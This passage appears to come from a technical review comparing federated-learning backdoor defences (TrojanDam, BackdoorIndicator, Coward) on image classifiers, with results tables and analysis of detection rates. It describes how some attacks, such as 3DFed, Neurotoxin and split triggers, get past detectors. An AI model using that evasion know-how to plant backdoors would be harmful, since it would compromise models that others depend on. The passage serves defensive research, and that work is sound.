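Some of that clustering was inevitable, because the photographs were chosen for having the same predicted label. The check also used a well-trained model, whereas the server in the main experiments started the defence when main-task accuracy was only about 78%. CIFAR-100 is an unusually close substitute for CIFAR-10, and the operator of a medical or industrial system may have nothing comparable. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), who propose another federated defence in *MARS*, warn that a shadow dataset may differ significantly from the real training data. This is one reason they score each client's model from its weights alone.

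Shadow images may be useful even if they do not closely resemble task data. Their labels are the model's own predictions, so training on them mainly preserves what the model already does. When a prediction is confident, its cross-entropy gradient is close to zero at first and grows only if the flood images start to change that prediction. The shadow set would then help keep the model's predictions stable, which requires less resemblance to task data than locating the task's weights does.

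An anchor can also preserve a backdoor that is already in the model. If some shadow images partly activate the backdoor, the model will give them the attacker's target label, and training on them will reinforce it. Pang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they trained a clean copy from a backdoored model's predictions. The main TrojanDam experiments avoid reinforcing an existing backdoor because the defence starts before the attack.

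When the task is CIFAR-10, the shadow and flood sets both come from CIFAR-100 by default. The method therefore relies on the same kind of photograph to resemble task data in the shadow set and to interfere with triggers in the flood set. The sets differ in the added noise, but the difference in labels is probably more important: shadow labels agree with the model's predictions, while most flood labels contradict them.

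### How averaging could cancel a backdoor

A single weight is enough to show the intended effect. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Ten clients take part in a round, and the one malicious client pushes the weight by +1. If the nine honest clients leave the weight alone, the average moves by +0.1. If each of them pushes back by 0.1, the average moves by

$$\frac{1 - 9 \times 0.1}{10} = +0.01$$

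Each honest push is only a tenth the size of the attacker's, but together they remove 90% of its effect.

Over many rounds, the gap can grow much wider. Suppose each honest client pushes back by $0.1x$ when the weight is a distance $x$ from the value that suits the task. The weight stops moving when $9 \times 0.1x = 1$, at a distance of about 1.1. Without this resistance, it would move by 60 in 600 rounds. With four attackers and six honest clients, it would stop at about 6.7, so resistance becomes much less effective as more of the clients are attackers.

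OOD training is supposed to create this resistance. Honest clients rarely update some parameters because their loss hardly depends on them. If the server's training makes such a parameter matter to the task, an attacker who changes it also worsens the model's predictions on ordinary data, and honest training should move it back.

Dai and colleagues did not measure whether honest clients push back in this way, since their gradient measurements come from centralised training.

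The federated results also fit another explanation, in which the server mostly suppresses the backdoor itself. In every round, it trains the selected kernels on random labels, which may overwrite whatever the attacker has stored there. The server's changes enter the global model in full, while averaging divides a single attacker's changes by ten. Comparing honest clients' updates to the selected kernels with and without the OOD training would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because the server could keep overwriting a backdoor even in a round with few honest clients, whereas cancellation depends on having enough of them.

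### Results against one malicious client

In the main experiments, 100 simulated clients trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the server selecting 10 clients per round. The clients' data were mildly uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The server began OOD training at round 400, and the attack began at round 430. One malicious client then took part in every round, for 600 rounds in most tests and for 100 when the attacker optimised the trigger. Dai and colleagues started the attack early because early attacks are difficult for existing defences to stop. They did not start it even earlier because honest updates were still large then, and the backdoor had little effect.

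The attacker trained its local model with projected gradient descent, Neurotoxin or Chameleon. Chameleon makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. The triggers included TaCT, which gives the target label only to triggered images from one class, so that a ship with the trigger is labelled "cat" but a frog with the trigger is not. The CerP and PFedBA attacks adjust the trigger itself during training.

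The table shows attack success rates for eight of the 14 combinations. The middle column gives the lowest rate that any of eight other defences achieved against that attack.

| Attack | Adaptive clipping only | Best other defence | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, blended | 79.49% | 42.44% (DeepSight) | 10.00% |
| Neurotoxin, semantic | 64.42% | 51.84% (BackdoorIndicator) | 14.92% |
| Neurotoxin, edge-case | 67.27% | 18.65% (BackdoorIndicator) | 12.27% |
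| Neurotoxin, TaCT | 95.11% | 0.25% (FLAME) | 1.10% |
| Chameleon, blended | 78.91% | 40.77% (BackdoorIndicator) | 22.60% |
| Chameleon, edge-case | 51.66% | 12.89% (BackdoorIndicator) | 20.67% |
| CerP | 79.09% | 41.69% (BackdoorIndicator) | 30.76% |
| PFedBA | 97.47% | 82.68% (DeepSight) | 35.97% |

TrojanDam had the lowest backdoor success rate in 11 of the 14 combinations. This is a demanding comparison because it sets TrojanDam against the best of the other defences in each combination, while a real server has to choose one defence before it knows which attack to expect. FLAME, for instance, nearly eliminated the TaCT backdoor trained with Neurotoxin, but the blended one still succeeded 88.84% of the time.

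The 10.00% for the blended trigger may mean the backdoor had no effect, since even a clean ten-class model can score about that much.

Optimised triggers were the hardest to suppress. Under every other defence, PFedBA reached a success rate of around 80% within ten rounds. TrojanDam held it to 35.97% over 100 rounds, but how far it would have risen over 600 is unknown. PFedBA may be hard to suppress because it aligns the gradients of the backdoor task with those of the main task. Honest updates cancel the attacker's by opposing them, and they oppose them less when the gradients are more closely aligned.

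Dai and colleagues also varied the attacker's learning rate and how uneven the clients' data were, using the blended trigger with Neurotoxin. Across nine settings, attack success under TrojanDam ranged from 8.09% to 23.45%. The worst result came with moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5) and the highest learning rate, where attack success under BackdoorIndicator was 80.39%. Attacks also succeeded less often under clipping alone when the data were most uneven (0.2), so TrojanDam's lower rates there do not mean that uneven data help the defence.

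Li and Dai designed BackdoorIndicator, the main competing defence in these tests, and also helped design TrojanDam, so they presumably know how to configure BackdoorIndicator. But TrojanDam was designed to fix BackdoorIndicator's weakness in early training, and the main tests start the attack in that period. The gap between the two methods could be smaller if attacks began later.

### When the attacker controls several clients

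In the next experiments, the attacker controlled two, three or four of the ten clients in every round. They also included the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger and the attacker uses the whole trigger at test time.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Adaptive clipping only | FoolsGold | FreqFed | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, blended | 20% | 87.05% | 10.66% | 50.90% | 11.22% |
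| Neurotoxin, blended | 30% | 87.77% | 10.92% | 15.56% | 10.29% |
| Neurotoxin, blended | 40% | 89.03% | 13.10% | 12.91% | 15.62% |
| DBA | 40% | 96.84% | 10.38% | 92.04% | 29.58% |

FoolsGold did about as well as TrojanDam against Neurotoxin and much better against DBA, with main-task accuracy about two to four percentage points higher in both cases. It gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, so it is suited to defending against an attacker who controls several clients with the same goal. A single malicious client has no matching updates to give it away, and in that setting the blended backdoor succeeded 75.42% of the time. The two methods act at different points in the round, so a server could probably run both, but Dai and colleagues do not report testing them together.

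The DBA and Neurotoxin tests used different training methods as well as different triggers, so TrojanDam's weaker result against DBA does not show that splitting a trigger defeats the defence. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tried to isolate the effect of splitting. They ran 875 federated experiments, including a comparison missing from earlier work, in which the same number of attackers all train on the complete trigger.

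Adding attackers raised attack success in every measured run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers made much less difference when both versions of the attack had the same amount of tuning, with effects ranging from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5. The effect depended largely on how the pieces were laid out. DBA's usual compact layout brought no gain, but pieces in the corners of the image worked better than the complete trigger on CIFAR-10.

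Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger often responds to one piece alone. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence might therefore weaken the full trigger but leave a working piece behind. Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 29.58% for DBA under TrojanDam but none for the separate pieces, so this figure may not capture everything the attacker planted.

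### Other networks and datasets

TrojanDam led less consistently on other networks, with the lowest attack success rate in 8 of 12 tests on ResNet34 and 5 of 9 on VGG16. The blended trigger was the most persistent. It succeeded at least 27.7% of the time on ResNet34 under all three training methods, compared with about 10% on ResNet18 under two of them.

Other defences sometimes did much better:

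- On ResNet34, BackdoorIndicator held a TaCT backdoor trained with Neurotoxin to 0.34%, compared with 18.35% under TrojanDam.
- On VGG16, FLAME held a blended backdoor trained with Chameleon to 10.13%, compared with 28.76%.
- Also on VGG16, BackdoorIndicator held an edge-case backdoor trained with projected gradient descent to 5.96%, compared with 25.13%.

However, these defences were inconsistent. Under FLAME, the same attack succeeded 10.13% of the time on VGG16 and 88.99% on ResNet18. Under TrojanDam, attack success never exceeded 36% in the main comparisons or in the additional tests on other networks and datasets. An operator who cannot predict the attack may reasonably prefer a method with a moderate worst result to one that works very well against some attacks but fails in other cases.

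On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD source, TrojanDam kept the success rate of every attack at or below 3.70%. The rate for the blended trigger trained with Neurotoxin fell from 65.20% to 0.31%. On EMNIST, TrojanDam cut the success rate of pixel-pattern attacks from about 100% to between 10% and 19%, but the results for its competitors are hard to interpret. With Neurotoxin, the attack success rate against FLAME is 100% after 200 rounds of poisoning in one table and 10.01% after 300 rounds in another. The paper's statement that only TrojanDam and BackdoorIndicator worked on EMNIST relies on the 100% figure.

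### The cost in main-task accuracy

In the 14 single-attacker tests on CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy averaged 88.3% with TrojanDam and 89.8% with clipping alone. The loss in individual tests ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. Some losses were larger on CIFAR-100. For example, accuracy fell from 68.60% to 64.45% with the edge-case trigger and projected gradient descent.

The exact loss of accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Two tables include the blended trigger with Neurotoxin and list identical attack success rates, but TrojanDam's accuracy is 87.92% in one (a loss of 3.1 points) and 88.99% in the other (a loss of 1.4 points).

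The loss of accuracy may also grow with time. In a much longer run at the default settings, accuracy was 86.67%, compared with 90.18% without an attacker. The backdoor had by then reached a 35% success rate, at round 2,104. TrojanDam evidently delays a persistent attacker for a long time but does not fully stop the attack.

Li and colleagues suggest that one reason for the loss is that an OOD mapping shares its outputs with the real task, so it can distort what the clients have taught the model. In *Coward*, they limit this distortion by always giving each OOD class the same task label. TrojanDam cannot easily do the same, because it relies on changing the labels to keep the selected kernels active.

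The server also has to label the shadow images, compute two sets of gradients to select kernels, and train on 1,100 images in every round. This extra computation is probably small for a server that coordinates many clients, but it would increase with a larger model.

### Independent evidence

All the results for TrojanDam come from its designers, and independent tests are hard to find. *Coward*, by a different group, tests six existing defences, including BackdoorIndicator but not TrojanDam. *BackFed* sorts its 17 defences into robust averaging, anomaly detection, repair after averaging and client-side protection. None of these categories covers defences in which the server retrains the model before broadcasting it.

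Li and colleagues found that when a server planted random OOD labels for BackdoorIndicator, a related method, clients' predictions on the OOD images became more biased towards particular classes, and the favoured class changed more from round to round. If TrojanDam's random labels have the same effect, its shadow labels could also become unstable, because they are the model's predictions on OOD images. The server might then have difficulty finding an even spread of labels, and the shadow set would be a poorer anchor.

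Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, although a real attacker has to add it before. They also found that the original Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned dataset for training and testing. Dai and colleagues may have avoided these errors, but their comparisons are reliable only if they ran several such attacks correctly.

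A replication could also make client participation more realistic. Dai and colleagues put one malicious client in every round of their main tests. *BackFed* instead gives the attacker 10% of all clients and lets the server select clients at random. With 100 clients and 10 selected per round, the average is still one malicious client per round, but about a third of the rounds would have none and others would have several. Honest clients would have time to undo the backdoor during the rounds without malicious clients, and the rounds with several would test whether enough honest clients remained to resist it.

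## Detecting malicious updates with a planted OOD task

A server can use a planted OOD task to identify and discard malicious updates, whereas TrojanDam averages in every client's update. Li and Dai's BackdoorIndicator flags a client whose model still performs part of the task very well, while Coward, from Li and colleagues, flags one whose model has lost it. Both rules are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which a new backdoor tended to preserve an old one with the same target label and overwrite one with a different label.

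### How BackdoorIndicator works

The server collects 800 OOD images and gives each a random label from the main task. In every round, it does the following:

1. Save the global model's batch-normalisation statistics.
2. Train the model on the OOD images, and save the new statistics separately.
3. Put the original statistics back and send the model to the selected clients, who train as usual and return their updates.
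4. Rebuild each client's model, load the OOD statistics into it, and test it on the OOD images.
5. For each task label, calculate the share of images with that label that the model still classifies that way, and note the highest share.
6. Discard the update if the highest share reaches a threshold. Average the remaining updates and add the result to the model from step 3.

The training loss in step 2 has the same form as TrojanDam's, cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the only data are the 800 OOD images. The server also trains the whole network, not only selected kernels.

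The server checks accuracy on each label separately because a backdoor should preserve only the part of the task that shares its target label. A malicious client's model might still classify all the "airplane" images correctly but none of the others, scoring 100% on that label but only about 10% overall. The server can also guess that the label with the highest accuracy is the attacker's target.

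Li and Dai set the threshold at 95% for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST. They lowered it to 85% for CIFAR-100 because a backdoor preserves the OOD task less well when there are more classes. With 100 labels, each has only about eight images, so the server flags a client whose model gets at least seven out of eight right for any label.

Step 4 loads the OOD statistics because a shift in the statistics could otherwise hide how much of the OOD task the weights still encode.

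### The original results

Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with severely uneven client data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2). In each of 250 rounds, one of that round's ten clients was malicious. They combined four kinds of trigger with four training methods and started each attack at three different points. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations for each starting point.

| Attack begins at round | Attack success without a defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success with BackdoorIndicator |
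|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.8% | 63.6% | 28.8% | 15.9% |
| 800 | 63.4% | 73.6% | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| 1,200 | 72.5% | 80.0% | 20.8% | 13.4% |

BackdoorIndicator had a higher true positive rate than the five other detectors in all 48 tests, and the lowest attack success rate in 45. Its best result was against a pixel pattern with ordinary poisoned training from round 1,200, where it caught 99.2% of malicious updates and flagged 15.0% of honest ones.

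Detection was weakest early in training. BackdoorIndicator detected only 16.8% of malicious updates when a semantic trigger was trained with Chameleon from round 400. Li and Dai note that honest updates become smaller and more alike as training continues, which reduces false alarms. They also found that larger training steps make a client's model forget the OOD task faster, so a malicious client's model may forget the task before the backdoor can preserve it.

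The missed updates did less damage than one might expect, because a backdoor is also harder to plant when honest updates are still large. This protection can fail if the attack continues. When Dai and colleagues ran a longer attack that began early, attack success reached about 40% before BackdoorIndicator's detection rate stabilised.

A high detection rate late in training does not always stop the attack either. In one of Li and Dai's tests, the client data were only mildly uneven and the attacker used a high learning rate. BackdoorIndicator caught 89.6% of the malicious updates, equivalent to missing about 26 in 250 rounds, but the attack success rate still reached 56.2%.

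Discarding a fifth or more of the honest updates had little effect on main-task accuracy. Across the 48 tests, accuracy ranged from 3.4 percentage points below that of undefended training to 3.0 points above it.

### How Coward works

Li and colleagues have revised *Coward* since 2025, and the details here come from the revised version. The server plants two associations in the model. One is a fixed labelling of the OOD classes, so that every handwritten 0 might be labelled "airplane" and every handwritten 1 "car". The other is a watermark, which is the server's own backdoor. The model should give any OOD image carrying the server's trigger one particular label, whatever character the image shows. By default the trigger is WaNet's subtle warp and the label is class 8, which is "ship" in CIFAR-10.

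The server trains on both associations together:

$$L_{\text{server}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x),\,\pi(y)\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_w} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(\tau(x)),\,y_m\big) + \lambda\,\lVert w - w^t\rVert_2$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. $D_p$ contains 1,000 OOD images, and $\pi$ assigns each OOD class its fixed task label. $D_w$ contains 200 of those images, $\tau$ adds the server's trigger to them, and $y_m$ is the watermark label. The last term keeps the model close to $w^t$, the global model before planting.

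One round has four steps:

1. Save the batch-normalisation statistics, train on this loss for five iterations, save the OOD statistics, and restore the originals.
2. Send the model to the clients, who train as usual and return their updates.
3. Load the OOD statistics into each client's model and measure how many of the 200 triggered images it still labels "ship".
4. Discard the update if the share is 5% or less, and average the rest.

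A malicious client that trains a backdoor with the target "airplane" should overwrite the watermark. Li and colleagues tested this in a small simulation in which ten clients took part in every round. One client behaved honestly for 20 rounds and then began planting a backdoor. Its watermark accuracy dropped to nearly zero, while the other nine clients' accuracy stayed high. With 100 clients and random selection, honest clients' accuracy varied more but was mostly above 50%. The statistics had to be swapped, because otherwise honest clients seemed to lose the watermark too.

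The 5% threshold is lenient. On CIFAR-10, a model that had forgotten the watermark and was guessing at random would still pass, because it would label about 10% of the triggered images "ship". The server therefore flags a client only if its model labels those images "ship" less than about half as often as random guessing would.

The rule can miss an attack when the attacker's target label is also the watermark label. By the logic of BackdoorIndicator, the backdoor should then preserve the watermark, and the server would accept the update. Li and colleagues tried nine watermark labels, but the attacker always targeted the tenth class, so their tests do not cover this case. If the server picks one of the ten labels at random, the chance of a match is one in ten.

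### The retest of BackdoorIndicator

Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on three tasks, with one malicious client in each round from 1,000 to 1,200. The attacker used a pixel pattern and the same learning rate as the honest clients. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Task | Dirichlet parameter | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 (mild) | 97.5% / 23.0% | 99.0% / 3.9% |
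| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 94.0% / 26.1% | 99.0% / 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 (severe) | 93.0% / 31.0% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0% / 47.0% | 98.0% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 81.0% / 47.8% | 100.0% / 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0% / 43.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 99.0% / 57.8% | 98.0% / 1.6% |
| EMNIST | 0.6 | 96.0% / 52.7% | 98.0% / 1.6% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 96.0% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

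The detectors differ much more in their false positives than in the attacks they catch, but the attacks they miss still matter. On CIFAR-10 with severely uneven data, the attack success rate was 24.2% under BackdoorIndicator and 10.0% under Coward, which is about the rate for a clean model.

Some of the gap comes from the OOD data. Both detectors used handwritten characters for the CIFAR-10 task, whereas Li and Dai had used CIFAR-100 photographs. When Li and colleagues switched to those photographs, BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate was 14.2% and Coward's was 6.7%.

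On the CIFAR-100 task, Li and Dai reported a false positive rate of 15.8% using CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD data. Li and colleagues got 44.6% in one test with the same image source, so the choice of images cannot explain the difference. Until someone finds the cause, BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate on tasks with many classes is uncertain.

Coward's results also depend on the watermark label. With mildly uneven data, the false positive rate ranged from 4.0% to 17.8% across the nine labels. Class 8, the label used in the main experiments, had the lowest rate. A server that chose one of the nine at random should expect a rate of about 9%. Even the worst label's rate was lower than BackdoorIndicator's 23.0% in the main comparison.

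### How many flagged clients are malicious

True and false positive rates can make a detector look more reliable than it is when most clients are honest. Take the CIFAR-10 results with severely uneven data, and suppose that one of ten clients is malicious. The expected share of flagged clients that are malicious is

$$\text{BackdoorIndicator: } \frac{0.93}{0.93 + 9 \times 0.31} = \frac{0.93}{3.72} = 25\%$$

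$$\text{Coward: } \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 9 \times 0.096} \approx \frac{0.99}{1.85} \approx 53\%$$

BackdoorIndicator therefore flags about three honest clients for every malicious one, and Coward flags nearly one.

If attackers are rarer, most flags are false. Suppose that only one of 100 clients is malicious and the server selects ten at random for each round. The malicious client then takes part in a tenth of the rounds, and the share of flags that are correct falls to about 3% for BackdoorIndicator and 9% for Coward. This assumes that honest clients trigger as many false alarms in rounds without an attacker as in rounds with one. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues measure the false-alarm rate in rounds without an attacker separately, and use precision, the share calculated here, for rounds with malicious clients.

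These figures matter most when an operator decides how to respond to a flag. Leaving an update out of one round does little harm to an honest client, but banning clients after one flag would mostly punish honest ones.

Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag. Over 200 rounds, an honest client takes part about 20 times. At the average rates above, BackdoorIndicator would flag it about six times and Coward about twice, while either detector would flag a malicious client 18 or more times. But these rates vary between clients. Li and colleagues found that honest clients with very uneven data are more likely to lose the watermark, so the same few may be flagged repeatedly.

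### Why honest clients look guilty

Most of BackdoorIndicator's false alarms seem to come from **OOD prediction bias**, the tendency of neural networks to assign unfamiliar inputs to an arbitrary class with high confidence. A classifier trained on photographs has no correct class for a handwritten G, but it may still label the G "truck" with 99% confidence. It may even label almost every handwritten character "truck".

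If an honest client's model predicts "truck" for nearly every OOD character, it scores close to 100% on the characters that the server randomly labelled "truck" and close to zero on those with the other nine labels. The model has completely forgotten the OOD task, but BackdoorIndicator uses only the highest score, so it flags the client. A model that remembers the "truck" labels because of a backdoor would get the same score.

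On CIFAR-10 with severely uneven data, Li and colleagues found that some honest clients' models came close to or exceeded the 95% threshold for one of the labels even when the server had planted nothing. Planting random labels made this worse, probably because similar characters can get different labels, so the network has no consistent way to treat them.

Li and colleagues measured the bias as the standard deviation of each model's predicted class probabilities on OOD images, which is zero if the model treats all classes as equally likely. Over all clients and rounds, the bias was lowest with Coward and highest with BackdoorIndicator, with undefended training in between. Clients with more bias were more likely to be wrongly flagged. At similar levels of bias, Coward flagged fewer honest clients, so its advantage does not come only from reducing the bias.

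The rest of the advantage comes from reversing the rule. An honest client's model that labels everything "ship" scores 100% on the watermark and passes. One that favours another class can still pass if the server's trigger changes enough predictions. In one example, a model put almost all the plain characters into two classes, but "ship" remained its most likely label for characters with the trigger.

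Bias can still cause false alarms under Coward. A model that labels everything "truck", with or without the trigger, scores zero on the watermark and looks malicious. The examples that Li and colleagues present are all correct decisions, so they do not show how often this happens. The threshold test gives a better idea of how well the scores separate honest clients from malicious ones:

| Watermark accuracy needed to pass | True positive rate | False positive rate |
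|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| 15% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 13.9% |

Nearly all malicious clients scored below 1%, so raising the threshold above 5% caught no more of them and added false alarms. At least 11% of honest clients' scores were between 5% and 20%, so the threshold has to be low. Small differences in these rates mean little, because Coward's false positive rate at its default settings on mildly uneven data varied from 2.4% to 4.2% between experiments.

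BackdoorIndicator has less room to adjust its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest clients, and even a higher threshold would still flag honest models that score close to 100% on one label.

### Stealthier attacks

An attacker can try to avoid detection by making smaller changes to the model. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger and half the usual learning rate.

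| Training method | BackdoorIndicator, true / false positives | Attack success | Coward, true / false positives | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 93.0% / 34.7% | 4.9% | 100.0% / 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 92.0% / 34.1% | 5.5% | 97.5% / 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.5% / 31.7% | 79.1% | 99.5% / 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Chameleon | 87.0% / 33.8% | 8.4% | 94.5% / 9.1% | 26.1% |

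Detectors that compare updates did much worse. FLAME, for example, caught at most 30.5% of the malicious updates in these four tests. A planted task has an advantage because the server measures how training affected the task, and even a small update can preserve or erase it.

The exception was Neurotoxin, where BackdoorIndicator missed nearly half of the malicious updates. It had done better in Li and Dai's own test of Neurotoxin with a blended trigger from round 1,200, where it caught 78.4% of malicious updates and held attack success to 7.4%.

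Against the Chameleon attack, Coward missed about 11 malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator about 26, yet the attack was three times as successful under Coward. Each figure probably comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. The timing of the misses could also matter, since a backdoor fades once the server stops accepting malicious updates.

### When attackers are in the majority

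Many detectors look for outliers, assuming that most clients are honest. BackdoorIndicator and Coward judge each model separately, so in principle they should work regardless of how many clients are malicious. Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator with up to 60% malicious clients, where it caught 93.8% of malicious updates and kept the attack success rate at 6.1%.

Li and colleagues went up to 70%. In some tests the attackers all planted the same backdoor, in others they used DBA to split one trigger between them, and in others each attacker had its own trigger and target.

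| Attackers | Share of clients | BackdoorIndicator, true / false positives | Attack success | Coward, true / false positives | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backdoor | 50% | 99.1% / 16.3% | 12.2% | 100.0% / 8.2% | 9.9% |
| Same backdoor | 70% | 99.4% / 44.6% | 40.5% | 100.0% / 11.2% | 10.5% |
| DBA | 70% | 98.8% / 15.8% | 11.9% | 100.0% / 11.2% | 10.3% |
| Separate backdoors | 50% | 93.7% / 38.2% | 32.6% | 98.5% / 15.0% | 10.1% |
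| Separate backdoors | 70% | 81.3% / 14.0% | 66.7% | 86.2% / 14.6% | 24.7% |

Li and colleagues write that Coward consistently caught more than 99% of malicious updates in these tests, but their results for separate backdoors are lower, and 86.2% is a substantial drop. At that rate, with seven attackers and three honest clients, Coward would let through about one malicious update and 2.6 honest ones per round. Attackers would then supply about 27% of the averaged update, compared with 10% for a single attacker among ten clients when the server has no detector.

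The gap in Coward's rule might explain the drop. Coward missed 13.8% of the updates, close to the one in seven it would miss if one of the seven attackers targeted the watermark label. But this is only a guess, and BackdoorIndicator, which has no watermark, also missed more updates in that test.

Attacks can also succeed despite a high average detection rate. When 70% of clients planted the same backdoor, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.4% of updates, yet attack success reached 40.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to brief detection failures, during which many attackers can strengthen the backdoor at once.

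The DBA results are weaker evidence than they look if they cover only the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues audited 15 papers that use DBA as a baseline and found none that tested whether single pieces of the trigger still worked. In their own experiments, defences that filter updates handled split and complete triggers similarly, so catching DBA may show little more than that a defence can handle several attackers.

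### Attacks that imitate honest training

Wan and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator independently in *MARS*, using CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data and four malicious clients among the 20 in each round. The attacks were model replacement, in which the attacker scales up its update; CerP, which adjusts the trigger and keeps the poisoned model close to an honest one; and 3DFed. In 3DFed, several clients hide their updates with noise that cancels out in the average, send decoy models, and adapt based on whether the server accepted their earlier updates.

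| Attack | OOD data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Traffic signs | 97.5% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Model replacement | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 0% | 10.3% |
| CerP | Traffic signs | 37.5% | 0.6% | 71.9% |
| CerP | CIFAR-100 | 47.5% | 0.6% | 72.0% |
| 3DFed | Traffic signs | 0% | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| 3DFed | CIFAR-100 | 0% | 17.5% | 97.9% |

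Wan and colleagues suggest that BackdoorIndicator relies on an effect that its designers observed only in unconstrained backdoor training. An attacker who restricts how the poisoned model can change may weaken that effect. Wan and colleagues' own detector, which uses only the models' weights, caught every malicious update in the same tests.

The 3DFed result contradicts Li and Dai, who reported that BackdoorIndicator caught 98.3% of 3DFed's updates and limited attack success to 6.7%. In both studies, a fifth of the clients in each round were malicious. Li and Dai's test had more uneven client data and included 360 malicious updates. Wan and colleagues' rates are all multiples of 1/40 for malicious clients and 1/160 for honest ones, which suggests that they measured only ten rounds.

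A short test could exaggerate a temporary failure, but that probably doesn't explain a drop from 98.3% to zero. The two groups may have configured the attack or the detector differently. Until someone reproduces one of the results, an operator should not count on BackdoorIndicator to stop 3DFed.

### Detection compared with suppression

Detection can discard honest updates. When clients' data are severely uneven, BackdoorIndicator discards nearly a third of them and Coward about a tenth. TrojanDam, which uses suppression, discards none, but it shrinks any update longer than the average, so an honest client with a large update loses some influence.

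If a server repeatedly discards updates from a client with unusual data, the model may never learn from that data, even though accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly changes.

Coward discarded fewer honest updates than BackdoorIndicator, but its model was slightly less accurate. On the three CIFAR-10 tests in the retest, main-task accuracy was 90.4% to 90.8% with Coward and 91.2% to 91.5% with BackdoorIndicator. Planting the watermark may itself reduce accuracy. TrojanDam reduced accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average in its own tests, but those used different attacks and began earlier in training, so the figures are not directly comparable.

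False alarms also give a missed malicious update more weight in the average. If BackdoorIndicator wrongly discards 31% of nine honest updates, about 6.2 remain, and a malicious update that gets through makes up 14% of the average instead of 10%. With Coward's false-alarm rate of 9.6%, it makes up 11%. Li and Dai saw this effect with FLAME, where attacks sometimes succeeded more often than with no defence.

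Li and colleagues point out that once a backdoor is in the global model, BackdoorIndicator's OOD task may help maintain it, because some of the task's random labels match the attacker's target. Coward's watermark, however, normally has a different label from the backdoor, so planting it again in each round might gradually weaken the backdoor.

TrojanDam suppresses backdoors even though its random labels also include the attacker's target, so BackdoorIndicator could be suppressing backdoors as well as detecting them. In one of Li and Dai's tests, Neurotoxin planted a blended trigger starting in round 400, and BackdoorIndicator accepted about 140 malicious updates, 56% of the total. Attack success reached 26.1%, compared with 78.9% without a defence. Planting the OOD task but accepting every update would show how much of that reduction comes from detection.

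Suppression is easier to justify early in training, when BackdoorIndicator misses the most malicious updates. Coward's early performance is unknown because all the attacks in its main tests began at round 1,000. Early in training, large honest updates might erase the watermark and cause more false alarms. A server could start with suppression and add detection once honest updates become smaller, though the two planted tasks might interfere with each other.

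Li and colleagues also propose combining the two detection rules by planting both an OOD labelling and a watermark, then checking whether the labelling is preserved and whether the watermark is erased. A backdoor whose target matched the watermark label would escape Coward's test, but it might still preserve the labelling of OOD images assigned that label. Flagging a client on either sign would bring back many of BackdoorIndicator's false alarms, while requiring both would miss any attacker that avoided one of them.

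## Choosing the OOD data and training settings

Anyone setting up one of these defences has to choose a source of images, how many to use, how to label them and how heavily to train on them. TrojanDam, BackdoorIndicator and Coward each varied some of these settings for their own method. Nearly all of their tests used CIFAR-10 and one kind of attack, so the results are more useful for comparing options than for predicting how well a defence will work on another task.

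### Where the images come from

How well TrojanDam works depends heavily on the source of its flood images, the ones with random labels. Dai and colleagues tested four sources against a blended trigger trained with Chameleon. One was 300K Random Images, a mixed collection of photographs. They also varied the source of the shadow images, which take the place of task data. The table gives attack success rates. With clipping alone, the rate was 78.9%.

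| Flood images | CIFAR-100 as shadow data | 300K Random Images as shadow data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| 300K Random Images | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| EMNIST characters | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Random noise | 55.7% | 63.3% |

Dai and colleagues note that even noise did better than FoolsGold and FLAME. But DeepSight held the same attack to 43.7% without needing to collect OOD images, so an operator who had only characters or noise would have done better with DeepSight.

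Characters and noise cannot serve as shadow data because the model's predictions on them do not cover every class. An operator can check candidate images in advance by running the current model on them and counting how many it assigns to each class.

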